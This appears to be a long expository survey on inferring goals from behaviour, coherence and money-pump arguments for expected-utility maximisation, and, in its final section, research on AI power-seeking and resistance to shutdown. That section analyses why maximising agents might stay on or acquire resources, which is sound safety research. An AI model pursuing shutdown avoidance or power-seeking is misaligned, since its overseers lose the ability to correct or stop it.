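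Armstrong sketches two programs that would behave like this. In the first, the lowest level has one goal, gripping B, and two suggested ways to achieve it, turning on the radio or closing the gripper around B. The radio suggestion rests on a false belief, which perhaps arose because vibrations once shook B loose. The program tries the radio, finds that it isn't holding B, and tries the gripper.

In the second program, the lowest level has an extra goal called "enjoyment" and correctly predicts that turning on the radio will achieve it. The name alone proves nothing, since a programmer can give a variable any name. But turning on the radio is now a successful action in pursuit of a goal the rest of the robot doesn't have.

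An observer who assumed that the robot maximised expected utility would have to explain its behaviour with the radio as a preference or a random error, whichever program it was running. The second program includes a goal that the radio serves, but both explanations would be wrong for the first, which includes neither a preference for music nor a random fault.

Experiments might help distinguish the two programs. If B is already in the gripper when the lowest level starts, the first program has nothing to do, while the second still turns on the radio. But a robot with a slightly different false belief, such as that music keeps B from slipping, would also turn on the radio.

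Reading the program would show which explanation is correct. With the first program, Armstrong thinks the robot clearly has the goal of storing A and makes a mistake along the way. With the second, he thinks the robot's "true goal" is underspecified and could be storing A, playing music or some mixture of the two.

He thinks the answer might depend on whether the system has preferences about its own preferences. If another part of the robot reviewed its performance and kept recommending that the enjoyment goal be deleted, that would be a strong reason to count storing A as the true goal and the music as noise.

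The example came from a conversation with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who also researches how to infer goals. He had described a simplified corporation that doesn't behave like a maximiser of shareholder value, because its employees don't all act in its interests. He asked whether an observer could still deduce from its behaviour and internal structure that shareholder value is its true goal. Armstrong objected that the employees have goals of their own. He also points out that a modern corporation's legal and human resources departments protect working conditions to some extent, even when this doesn't benefit shareholders, so the corporation's preferences about itself don't all favour shareholder value.

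Armstrong's test requires deciding which parts have authority over the others. The part that recommends deleting the enjoyment goal is just another part with a goal. Similarly, a shareholder and an employee might disagree about whether the human resources department is correcting the corporation or obstructing it.

Someone who only wants to predict the robot can avoid this question by using the program. *preferences as an instinctive stance* distinguishes prediction from the reason for attributing preferences to people, which is to find out what they want so we can satisfy it.

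### Why simplicity does not separate goals from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine the problem in general. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the person's biases and shortcuts. They assume that the observer already knows the person's whole policy, π, so more observations would not help. The observer has to find a pair for which

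p(R) = π.

Every reward function can be paired with a planner that produces π. An assistant with no other information can't keep its possible loss small, because whatever policy it follows, its loss under some possible reward function is at least half the largest possible loss.

An obvious solution is to choose the simplest pair, measured by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. But Armstrong and Mindermann show that three absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair can be:

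- a reward of 0 for everything, with a planner that follows π regardless;
- a reward of 1 for each action in π and 0 for any other, with a planner that picks the highest immediate reward;
- a reward of −1 for each action in π and 0 for any other, with a planner that picks the *lowest* immediate reward.

The first pair describes a driver who wants nothing and follows her route by rote. In the second, she wants only to make the turns she makes. In the third, she hates every turn she makes and always does what she hates most. Any pair that produces π contains enough information to write out π, so it can't be much simpler than π. These three pairs are only slightly more complex than π.

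For any pair of reward function and planner, reversing both leaves the behaviour unchanged. A driver who wants to save time and plans fairly well behaves exactly like one who wants to waste time and plans correspondingly badly. The two descriptions are about equally simple, so simplicity gives an observer little reason to prefer either.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any pair we would consider reasonable is much more complex than the absurd ones. A reasonable pair must include details of people's biases, such as why irrelevant numbers affect how much they will pay for chocolate more than how much they will pay for wine. It also depends on judgements about what is rational, which vary. In one experiment on the Allais choices, people disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

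One critic replies that a reasonable pair could be very complex and still be the simplest way to generate a person's behaviour. The critic adds that the same argument would apply to physics. One could describe the universe with initial conditions that contain its whole history and laws that do nothing, yet many people expect physicists to find the true laws by favouring simplicity. A commenter answers that simplicity may be enough to predict both people and the universe, but that people probably don't have a reward function in their heads that the simplest description could reveal.

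The critic seems right that the conjecture lacks strong support. Armstrong's best reply is that simplicity still would not distinguish a reasonable pair from its reverse.

Even that depends on what counts as "about equally simple". A common version of Occam's razor halves the probability of a hypothesis for every extra bit needed to describe it, so a difference of only ten bits would make one description about 1,000 times as likely as the other. But the choice of programming language may determine which description is shorter, so this gives the observer little reason to trust the answer.

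More data can't help either, because no observation can separate two theories that always make the same predictions, as *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about each other's motives. Cundy and Filan's model includes one, that the driver relies on her skills as a shortcut and not because she values doing so.

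### When the model of choice is slightly wrong

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which wrong assumptions about choice still lead to the right answer. If the observer assumes that the agent always acts optimally, the inference isn't guaranteed to be right when the agent behaves in any other way. With the exponential model, the observer recovers a reward function with the correct optimal policies if and only if, in every state, the agent's most likely actions are the best ones, even if its mistakes don't follow the exponential formula.

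The driver and the two-door robot fail this condition because each usually or always takes a worse route. A committee of subagents with vetoes may fail it too, since it can lack a single ranking under which any action is best. The theorem strictly applies only to agents that take every action at least occasionally, but *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests that many learning algorithms could work without this requirement.

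Recovering the optimal policies may not be enough, because an assistant that can't carry out the best policy needs to know how the others compare. An observer using the exponential model can still rank *all* policies correctly if the value of β is wrong, but not if the model is wrong in any other way.

These results don't distinguish small errors from large ones. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) therefore measures the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies the same way. It proves that under the exponential model, an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can produce an error of almost 1.

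Suppose an agent with a β of 0.5 chooses between two actions, and the first is better by 0.01. It picks the first action 50.125 per cent of the time. If the second were better by 0.01, it would pick the first action 49.875 per cent of the time. A shift of a quarter of a percentage point therefore reverses the inferred preference. This mistake would hardly matter to the agent, because the two actions are almost equally good. The measure is designed to ignore the overall size of rewards, and Skalse and Abate accept that other measures might allow weaker guarantees.

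Assuming the wrong discount factor can cause a more serious error. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 is offered a deal that loses it 90,000 points now and gains it 100,000 at the next step. It is indifferent, because −90,000 + 0.9 × 100,000 = 0. An observer who assumes a factor of 0.91 might explain the indifference by inferring that the immediate loss is 91,000. An assistant that used this figure with the correct discount factor would value the deal at −1,000, and would give up other things worth as much as 1,000 points to avoid a deal that the agent doesn't mind.

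Skalse and Abate prove that however close the observer's discount factor is to the agent's, the error in the inferred reward function can be at least 0.5, which they describe as very large. In 2022, they had expected a nearly correct discount factor to lead to a nearly correct reward function. The result matters in practice because estimates of how much people discount the future vary considerably. The error can be just as large if the observer is slightly wrong about how actions change the world.

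These are worst cases, and they assume that almost any reward function is possible. The example above needs two huge rewards that nearly cancel out. If the observer knows that only a single step earns a reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal, and the problem disappears. Wikispeedia comes close to this, which may partly explain why even the standard method had some success there. But restricting the candidate reward functions helps only if the true one is still among them.

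Skalse and Abate conclude that people should use inverse reinforcement learning cautiously, check the reward functions it produces, and perhaps combine it with other kinds of data. For agents with plan libraries, it would be useful to have data on which options they consider. An observer could learn more by asking the driver whether she knows the direct route than by watching another hundred trips. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues, who found that a mistake about the available choices can sometimes be catastrophic.

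## Whether the threat of exploitation forces agents to maximise expected utility

Some AI safety researchers have argued since about 2007 that capable agents will eventually have to choose like expected-utility maximisers. They argue that if an agent's choices fit no utility function, somebody can offer it a series of trades that leaves it worse off by its own preferences. They expect developers and competition to weed out systems with this weakness, leaving only those that choose like maximisers. If they are right, an observer who assumes expected-utility maximisation would make fewer mistakes.

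The computer scientist Steve Omohundro published an early version of the argument that the threat of exploitation forces capable agents to maximise expected utility, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, developed it. The argument assumes that agents who violate the axioms of expected utility can be exploited, and that capable agents can't be. Even if both premises are true, the conclusion predicts little unless we also restrict what utility can depend on, because any behaviour maximises some utility function over histories.

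### Paying to go round in a circle

The first premise is most convincing for cyclic preferences. Suppose the car buyer, who prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, would pay more than $100 for each swap to a car she prefers. She owns A, and a dealer charges $100 per swap, so she swaps A for B, then B for C, then C for A. She now has the car she started with and $300 less, and the dealer can begin again. Philosophers call such a series of trades a *money pump*.

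She can escape this pump by looking ahead. If she knows that the dealer will make these three offers and stop when she refuses one, she'll see that taking C would lead her to pay for A as well. She prefers B to A, so she stops at B. She has paid $100 for a car she likes better, which is no loss.

A cleverer dealer can exploit her foresight. Suppose he offers her a car in three stages.

1. She can take A for a fee of $100, or wait.
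2. If she waits, she can take C for free, or wait again.
3. If she waits again, she can take either A or B for free.

She works backwards from the last stage, where she would take B because she prefers it to A. At the second stage she is therefore choosing between C and B, and would take C. So at the first stage she is choosing between paying $100 for A and getting C for free. She prefers A to C by more than $100, so she pays, although she could have had the same car for nothing by waiting twice. This pump is *forcing*, meaning that her preferences require every step.

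People who make the Allais choices can lose money too. Suppose someone holds a lottery ticket that pays $2,400 if a number drawn from 1 to 100 is 34 or lower. She pays $1 to exchange it for one that pays $2,500 if the number is 33 or lower. The organiser then announces that the number is 34 or lower. She now has a 1 in 34 chance of winning nothing, and if certainty matters enough to her, she pays another $1 to swap her ticket for a sure $2,400. Her first ticket would have paid the same amount, so the two swaps have left her $2 poorer. If the number had been higher than 34, she would have been $1 poorer. Someone who foresaw the second swap would have kept the original ticket.

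The premise that violating an axiom exposes an agent to exploitation fails for the continuity axiom. A robot that ranks avoiding a fall above everything else violates continuity, but nobody has found a series of trades that guarantees it a loss. Although it will give up as much to remove a one-in-a-billion risk of falling as to remove a 10 per cent risk, each time it gets something it values more than what it gives up.

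A swindler might try to sell the robot imaginary protection. But the robot should ask whether spending the same resources on a better stair sensor would reduce the risk more, and it probably would.

### What the theorems prove

Yudkowsky has described a large family of "coherence theorems" that all seem to support expected utility. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) examined the theorems usually cited and found none that proves an agent must either maximise expected utility or risk pursuing a *dominated* strategy. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

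| Theorem or argument | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker–Jeffrey | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms fit an expected-utility function | Any link between breaking the axioms and losing something |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent will accept bets that guarantee a loss if its degrees of belief break the rules of probability | Any restriction on preferences |
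| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | Any restriction on preferences, and any mention of losses |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated only if it maximises expected utility for some probabilities | An argument for completeness and transitivity, which it assumes |

The complete class theorem comes closest to showing that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid exploitation, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete, meaning that they can rank all their options. Thornley finds a similar gap in Omohundro's derivation, which overlooks completeness and so treats any preferences without cycles as a full ranking.

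A critic of the post replied that a coherence theorem is easy to state. Suppose an agent has a price for switching from any possible world to any other. If no loop of switches would make it pay more than it gets back, its preferences contain no cycles. The critic added that English summaries of theorems always leave out some assumptions. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it only rules out cycles. It also assumes completeness, because it starts from an agent that can price every switch. By the end, the two agreed on the mathematics and disagreed mainly about whether earlier writers had made a mistake.

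Completeness matters for the other axioms as well. In his 2022 book of money-pump arguments, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson assumes that the agent's preferences are complete when he argues for transitivity, independence and continuity. A trader can exploit the car buyer without that assumption, because the buyer's preferences form a cycle. But the transitivity axiom also covers indifference, and Thornley doubts that any money pump can establish this stronger requirement for an agent with gaps in its preferences.

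### A pump for preferences with gaps

Suppose the person choosing between law and music has an offer from a law firm at the higher salary, A+. An orchestra then offers her a job, B. She has no preference between A+ and B, and she swaps A+ for B. The law firm then offers her a job at the original salary, A. She has no preference between A and B either, so she swaps again. She ends up with A, although she could have kept A+.

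Ruth Chang suggested a pump like this in 1997. It is weaker than the car dealer's pump because the agent's preferences permit both swaps without requiring either. If she tossed a coin to decide each swap, she would end up with A a quarter of the time. A gap therefore exposes her to a loss she can avoid without acting against any of her preferences.

To avoid this, Thornley proposes the rule that an agent should never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. Once she has turned down A+, she can't take A, so she stays with the orchestra. He argues that the rule protects an agent from every pump that relies on gaps.

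Thornley shows that the rule never forces her to choose an option she likes less, as long as her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming, and she can work backwards from the last one. The rule would be less attractive if it did. Under these conditions, she would turn down A+ only if doing so led to at least one option that wasn't worse than A+. Suppose the only such option is C, and the rule forbids another option, D, because D is worse than A+. The rule would make her act against her preferences only if she preferred D to C. But then C would be worse than D, and D worse than A+, so by transitivity C would be worse than A+, contradicting our assumption.

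Surprises can still leave her worse off. If the orchestra goes bankrupt the day after she turns down A+, she may have to choose between A and unemployment, and the rule forbids both. But a maximiser that preferred the orchestra would be in the same position. Thornley attributes such losses to a lack of information rather than to a defect in the agent's preferences.

### Memory, resolve and intention

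The rule makes her choices depend on her past. A second person with the same preferences, who faces the same choice between A and B but has never been offered A+, can take either job, while the first person has to keep B. An observer who knew only their preferences and present options could not explain the difference. As with the two copies of Rosie, we can restore the MDP description by adding the missing fact to the state, but here the state must include every rejected option that might still matter.

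In the philosopher Edward McClennen's 1990 theory of *resolute choice*, the past also affects what an agent should choose. A resolute agent selects the best plan at the outset and carries it out, even if it would prefer to do something else when the time comes. The car buyer could defeat the clever dealer by resolving to wait twice and then take A for free, but at the last stage she would have to take A even though B was also free and she preferred B. The rule about rejected options never requires someone who knows what is coming to act against her preferences in this way, because it only settles choices that her preferences leave open.

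An intention of the kind Bratman described would protect her too. If she decided on a career in music, the filter on her options would discard the offer of A because it clashed with her plan, so she wouldn't need to remember A+. But she would also miss some opportunities that the rule would let her take. For example, the filter would discard a law job at five times the salary unless an override let it through.

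This suggests a use for commitment besides saving computation. Bratman and colleagues gave their agent stable intentions because it has limited time to think. An agent with gaps in its preferences has a reason to keep track of its earlier decisions even if thinking takes no time.

### Petersen's theorems

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves more general results about agents with gaps in their preferences. He distinguishes two kinds of safety. An *unexploitable* agent's preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss. An *opportunistic* agent is safer still, because it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences would permit either.

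If there is no uncertainty, an agent can easily avoid being exploited. Its preferences must not contain a loop in which every option is at least as good as the one before and at least one is strictly better. An agent with no such loop can choose one step at a time without looking ahead.

To be opportunistic, the agent also needs a way to choose between plans it can't rank. Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, works roughly as follows.

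1. The agent lists the plans that are acceptable given its current options.
2. It removes any plan that was worse, at an earlier point, than another plan on the list.
3. It picks any of the plans that remain.

Theories of choice over time disagree about how an agent should treat its own future decisions, so Petersen examines naive agents, sophisticated agents and McClennen's resolute agents. A naive agent picks its favourite plan at each step and may replace it at the next. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will do later and takes that as given.

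If the agent knows which choices it will face, the rule makes both naive and sophisticated agents opportunistic. When chance is involved, the proof for naive agents, but not for sophisticated ones, assumes that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. Resolute agents are the easiest case because they never adopt a plan that was inferior at the start and never abandon the plan they adopt.

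### Whether the gaps survive

An agent that follows such a rule may gradually lose the gaps in its preferences, because every option it rejects restricts what it can choose later. Petersen calls this *trammelling*. If the agent ended up behaving as though its preferences were complete, the conclusion of the argument from exploitation would still hold for its behaviour.

Petersen replies with the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water. Both are five metres away, in different directions. Once the mule sets off towards the water, we can predict that it will drink, but it was free to go either way when it chose its plan.

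John Wentworth, an early defender of incomplete preferences, objected that this only moves the trammelling to the start, because the agent picks a plan and from then on acts as if it had complete preferences. Petersen answered that the agent might choose differently if it faced the same choice again, whereas an agent with a strict preference would not.

Each seems right about a different prediction. Someone who sees the mule walking towards the water can model the rest of its walk as utility maximisation. But the same model would wrongly predict that the mule will choose water tomorrow, or that a slightly larger bale of hay would have attracted it today.

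Petersen accepts that some trammelling occurs when the agent meets options it had never considered. Suppose the musician turned down A+ for B, and the law firm then unexpectedly offers her A. She must refuse it, so she behaves as though she preferred B to A. He proves a limit on this effect. If we can sort the options into classes, so that the agent can compare any two options in the same class but none from different classes, its choice stays open among at least as many options as there are classes. With one class of law jobs and one of music jobs, she could still choose between the best job in each.

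Many ordinary gaps don't meet that condition. The person choosing between law and music has no preference when the difference in salary is small, but a large enough rise in the law salary makes law better by both of her standards. The well-paid law job is then comparable with both the badly paid law job and the music job, which aren't comparable with each other, so the options can't be sorted into separate classes. Another of Petersen's results still applies to her. If no option is better than any of those on offer, and she can't compare those with one another, her choice among them stays open.

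### A contract between subagents

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and David Lorell give another argument against gaps in preferences, which doesn't need an outside exploiter. They argue that the parts of an agent with incomplete preferences can all do better by agreeing to complete them. Their example is two friends, John and David, who share a pizza and can each veto a swap.

| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
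|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John vetoes any swap from a mushroom pizza to an anchovy pizza, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Yet both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. If each gives up his veto, they can swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni.

Whether this is a good deal for both depends on how often each offer comes up. Suppose they start with mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time, and receive at most one offer. If they have mushroom, there is a 20 per cent chance that somebody offers anchovy. If they have anchovy, there is a 60 per cent chance that somebody offers pepperoni.

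| Agreement | John's expected utility | David's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Both give them up | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| John gives his up, and David does so with probability 1/3 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

David loses if both give up their vetoes, because he swaps away anchovy too often. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising the contract so that the chance of getting anchovy stays the same. In the last row, 10 percentage points of probability move from mushroom to anchovy and another 10 from anchovy to pepperoni. The net effect is to move 10 points from mushroom to pepperoni, which both prefer.

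The two friends now act like a single agent maximising John's utility plus twice David's, which is 4 for mushroom and 7 each for anchovy and pepperoni. Such an agent would always swap mushroom for anchovy. It would be indifferent between anchovy and pepperoni, so it could swap anchovy for pepperoni a third of the time.

Wentworth and Lorell sketch an argument that the same trick works whenever an agent prefers one option to another and can't compare either with a third. Such incomplete preferences would then be unstable, because the parts of the agent would always have a reason to sign another contract. Once there were no contracts left to sign, any remaining gaps in the agent's preferences would be equivalent to indifference, so the agent would maximise utility. The argument would also apply to markets, where somebody could earn money by arranging any such contracts that traders hadn't already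 made.

### Whether the contract is necessary

In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley replies that the two friends do badly because they judge each swap separately. He suggests that an agent with several utility functions should judge whole sequences of trades. It should reject a sequence if another is at least as good by every function and better by at least one, and choose freely among the rest. He calls this the Caprice Rule, after a similar rule by the philosopher Brian Weatherson.

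Suppose someone has the law job at the original salary, A, and knows that if she swaps it for B, she can then swap B for A+. A committee with vetoes refuses the first swap and so keeps A. Under the Caprice Rule, she rejects the plan of keeping A, because A+ is better by both of her standards. She can get A+ without first completing her preferences.

If she doesn't know that A+ is coming, she will sometimes miss it. But she won't know that she has missed anything, so she has no reason to change her preferences. Thornley concludes that the contract helps only when somebody with foresight sets the preferences of an agent who lacks foresight. Wentworth and Lorell had already noticed this oddity, and suggested that a designer, evolution or a training process might set the agent's preferences.

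Even a designer doesn't always gain by filling a gap. In Thornley's example, the agent has to choose between A and B. Half the time, choosing B would have led to A+, and half the time choosing A would have led to B+. If the agent chooses A with probability p, it misses an improvement with probability

0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5,

whatever p is. If the first situation comes up 60 per cent of the time, a designer can reduce the misses to 40 per cent by making the agent always choose B. Giving the agent foresight would eliminate them.

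Thornley's reply shows that an agent with gaps can avoid dominated plans, but such an agent may behave more like an expected-utility maximiser than the reply suggests. Suppose John and David applied the Caprice Rule to their policies for handling offers. Keeping both vetoes gives them 1.5 and 2.0, while the randomised contract gives them 1.6 and 2.1, so the rule would exclude keeping the vetoes. It would allow only policies to which no alternative is better for both, and if they can randomise, every such policy maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. Once they had picked one, an observer could predict how they would handle the offers they had planned for by treating them as a maximiser of that sum. The gap would still leave them free to pick a different policy at the start, and it would still affect how they dealt with offers they hadn't foreseen.

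Wentworth and Lorell present the argument as a sketch for others to make rigorous, and they list some problems with the contract. John and David may disagree about which offers are likely, and then there may be no terms that both accept, although they could perhaps bet on the disagreement. The value of a mushroom pizza also changes over time if they hope to trade it for something better, so the contract would have to specify a policy instead of a fixed ranking. Ngo's worry that subagents gain by exaggerating applies here too, since David has a reason to overstate how much he likes anchovy.

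Thornley also admits a weakness in his position. An agent that prefers X to Y normally resists any change that would reverse this preference, because it would then choose Y. An agent with a gap between X and Y has no such reason to protect the gap, because if it came to prefer X, it would choose X, which it doesn't now regard as a mistake. Thornley called this indifference to losing the gap an unsolved problem. An agent could therefore lose its gap even if nothing forces it to.

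### How strong the pressure is

Katja Grace claims only that incoherence creates a *force* towards goal-directed behaviour, which is easier to defend than the claim that capable agents must become maximisers. An agent that notices it is paying for trades that return it to where it started has a reason to stop, and a developer who notices this has a reason to intervene. How far this force pushes agents depends on how much they lose through inconsistency and how hard the inconsistency is to remove.

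The losses from exploitation may be small. To run a money pump, somebody has to know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them and have the goods the agent wants. Without such a person, the agent usually loses nothing, although a series of chance events can sometimes cause the same losses. Consistent preferences also give little protection against the usual forms of exploitation. A perfect expected-utility maximiser can still believe a fraudster's lies, give in to threats, or trade shares with someone who knows more about the company.

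Making preferences consistent takes effort that an agent could use for other things. A trading firm, for example, might earn more by improving its program's forecasts than by removing every cycle from the program's preferences. When an agent distinguishes many possible states of the world, it also can't feasibly calculate expected utilities exactly, or behave exactly as if it had. It can reduce the work by approximating or by using a coarser description of the world, but it will then make some choices that a maximiser wouldn't.

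An inconsistent agent may even have reasons not to make its successors consistent. Suppose the car buyer trained an assistant to shop for her and gave it only two of her three preferences, leaving out the one for A over C. The assistant would rank C first and A last. It might then pay to exchange A for C, which she would regard as paying to get a worse car.

Well-adapted organisations often lack consistent preferences. Suppose a company's board has three members. Alice ranks three projects Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. By majority vote, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Companies compete fiercely, yet many boards decide by majority vote. Either the cycles rarely do much damage or voting has advantages that outweigh the damage. A board can also protect itself by refusing to reopen a settled question, which is a crude version of the rule about rejected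 options.

More intelligent animals don't clearly have more consistent preferences. Psychologists have observed that many non-human animals come closer than people to satisfying the axioms of expected utility theory. One explanation is that people notice and care about more features of their situation, so they have more preferences to keep consistent. The comparison isn't decisive, because the animals face simpler choices.

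Defenders of convergence can reply that complete preferences are simpler. An agent with gaps in its preferences needs a special rule and a record of the options it has turned down. For many such agents, a designer could build an equally capable one with a single utility function and no record, and this might be easier. This seems a better argument than the threat of money pumps, at least for systems that people design deliberately. It is less persuasive for systems shaped by training, because training rewards good results in the situations it includes, and these may never involve a choice that reveals a gap.

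*Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) points out that an agent can be hard to exploit in one domain without having preferences about everything else. A chess program considers only legal moves and doesn't try to distract its opponent, but it still plays better than any person. Developers also select for traits other than consistency. According to the post, AI companies will probably prefer systems with limits on their actions, because a misaligned or malfunctioning system without such limits could make them lose all their digital resources.

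The post describes a trading system trained only to maximise profit, and a second system trained to copy the first except when the first would break the law. This might take two training runs instead of one, which is expensive but not prohibitive. One drawback, according to the post, is that actions are harder to judge than results, since a firm knows its profits every day while a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. The post also predicts that the preference for limited systems will weaken as AI becomes more capable and people give it broader tasks.

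### Testing an agent for cycles and gaps

The pressure towards consistency may differ so much between systems that testing a system may be the only way to find out how consistent it is. Language models are convenient to test because they can answer thousands of questions about which of two outcomes they would choose. But if a model must always name one outcome, its preferences will look complete even if they are not.

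An experimenter can start by counting cycles in the model's answers. Comparing three outcomes in pairs takes three questions, and two of the eight possible sets of answers form a cycle, so a model that answered at random would produce cycles a quarter of the time. A much lower rate would show that the tested model's answers have some order. The experimenter should also reverse the order in which each question lists the outcomes. If the model's answers change, they depend partly on the wording, and no utility function over the outcomes alone will fit them.

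The experimenter can look for gaps by sweetening one option. Suppose the model picks law over music half the time. If it has equal utilities for both and makes random errors according to the exponential formula with β = 1, raising the legal salary by an amount worth 0.5 units of utility should increase law's share to about 62 per cent. If it has a gap, law's share may stay at 50 per cent.

A further test checks whether an agent takes account of options it has turned down. The experimenter gives the model A+, lets it swap A+ for B, and then offers to swap B for A. In a separate conversation, the model chooses between A and B. A maximiser that gave up A+ for B would decline A in both conversations. An agent that has a preferential gap between A and B and follows Thornley's rule would decline A in the first conversation but might accept it in the second. An agent with the same gap that ignored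 its past choices might accept A in both.

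## Resource seeking, resistance to shutdown and extreme plans

Whether capable agents choose like expected-utility maximisers matters for safety, because many researchers expect maximisers to be dangerous almost regardless of their goals. In 2008, Omohundro argued that most goals give an agent reasons to gain resources and to avoid being switched off. A robot can't fetch coffee once it is switched off, and money or computing power would help it with nearly any task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called such aims *convergent*, because achieving them makes an agent more likely to succeed across a wide range of goals and situations.

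In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues turned part of this claim into theorems about MDPs. They measured power in a state by how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions. They proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to stay alive and keep options open. In Pac-Man, for example, being caught by a ghost ends the game, and relatively few reward functions make that final state better than all the many states a player could reach by escaping.

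### Counting outcomes

Suppose a robot can either switch itself off, or stay on and go to the workshop, the garden or the storeroom. These four outcomes have utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, in any of 24 possible orders. A maximiser switches off only when switching off has a utility of 3, which happens in 6 orders. It stays on in the other 18, or three quarters of the total.

A satisficer that accepts anything worth at least 2 has two acceptable outcomes in every order, and switching off is one of them in 12 of the 24 orders. If the satisficer picks between the two at random, it switches off in 6 orders on average, so it also stays on in 18. A robot whose plan library holds only a recipe for switching off never stays on.

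| Agent | Orders in which it stays on, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Maximiser | 18 |
| Minimiser, which picks the worst outcome | 18 |
| Satisficer that picks acceptable outcomes at random | 18 on average |
| Satisficer that considers switching off first | 12 |
| Satisficer that considers switching off last | 24 |
| Plan library with only "switch off" | 0 |
| Plan library with only "go to the workshop" | 24 |

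*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) attributes the tendency to stay on to *retargetability*, meaning that changing an agent's goals can redirect it to other outcomes. The tendency can't come from maximising as such, since a minimiser has it too. In each of the 6 orders in which the maximiser switches off, swapping the utility of switching off with that of the workshop, the garden or the storeroom sends the maximiser there instead. These three swaps turn the 6 orders into 18 different ones.

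If every order that favours a smaller set of outcomes has n variants that favour a larger set, and no two orders share a variant, then at least n times as many orders favour the larger set. Turner and Tadepalli prove that this applies to any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the options, as long as the larger set contains n copies of the smaller one. Such rules include choosing at random among options that are good enough and choosing by the exponential formula from inverse reinforcement learning.

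The argument for shutdown resistance doesn't apply to the robot with one recipe, because its utilities don't affect what it does. It applies only partly to the satisficer that considers switching off before its other options, because that agent's choice depends on the order of its search as well as on utility.

An agent that nobody can redirect is also less useful. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, DQN, an early learning algorithm, explored too poorly to leave the first room, whatever values the designer gave to the game's treasures. A better explorer stays in that room if the key there is worth more than a sword outside, but leaves to get the sword if someone swaps the two values. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods will become more retargetable as they improve, because developers want to use them for many tasks.

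This makes a plan library less reassuring. Nobody can redirect the finished robot, but its developers might have been able to train it to follow any of the four recipes. If they chose a recipe without considering shutdown, three of the four choices would keep the robot on. We can't infer from this count how likely a real system is to resist shutdown, though, because developers don't assign rewards at random.

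### When power predicts what an agent will do

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defines power more generally as the range of lotteries over final outcomes that an agent can bring about through its later choices. He considers a maximiser whose utility function is drawn at random, in a way that favours no outcome, and asks which of two situations it will choose.

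If one situation offers every lottery that another does and some more, the maximiser is more likely to choose the first. Survival roughly fits this description, because an agent that stays on can usually do nothing and get the same result as if it had shut down. If a situation extends the range of lotteries in every direction, as extra money might, the maximiser is almost certain to choose it and will run a small risk to get there.

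Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so they don't fit either case. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In situation A, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving each of the others with a probability of 1/3. In situation B, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6.

| Agent's utilities | Expected utility in A | Expected utility in B |
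|---|---|---|
| One outcome worth 0, the others 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome worth 1, the others 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please chooses A, to protect itself from the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please chooses B. We can't say which situation a random maximiser is more likely to choose without knowing which kind of agent is more common. Tarsney uses this type of example to prove that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what a random maximiser will probably choose.

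Power is a better guide to what an agent will do if the agent has a good chance of getting *nearly absolute* power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Hardly any situation could be better for a maximiser. Tarsney thinks that the convergence of goals may be of relatively little use for predicting behaviour in a world with many rivals, where seeking power is risky and rules out a quiet life.

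He assumes throughout that agents maximise expected utility, although he doubts that the threat of exploitation forces them to. Some of his conclusions should still hold for other agents. Gaps in an agent's preferences don't generally make resources less attractive. For example, a committee whose members want different pizza toppings would probably still accept free money. Strictly ranked goals might make resources *more* attractive, because a robot that ranks avoiding a fall above everything else can always use more resources to make a fall slightly less likely. But an agent limited to a plan library won't collect resources unless the library includes a plan for doing so.

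### From useful to pursued

Even a maximiser doesn't necessarily pursue everything that would help it reach one of its goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) separates the claim that power would help agents from the claim that they will pursue it. The second claim is harder to establish because agents have several goals and may not sacrifice the others to achieve one. Showing that AI systems would disempower humanity also requires showing that they don't mind the consequences.

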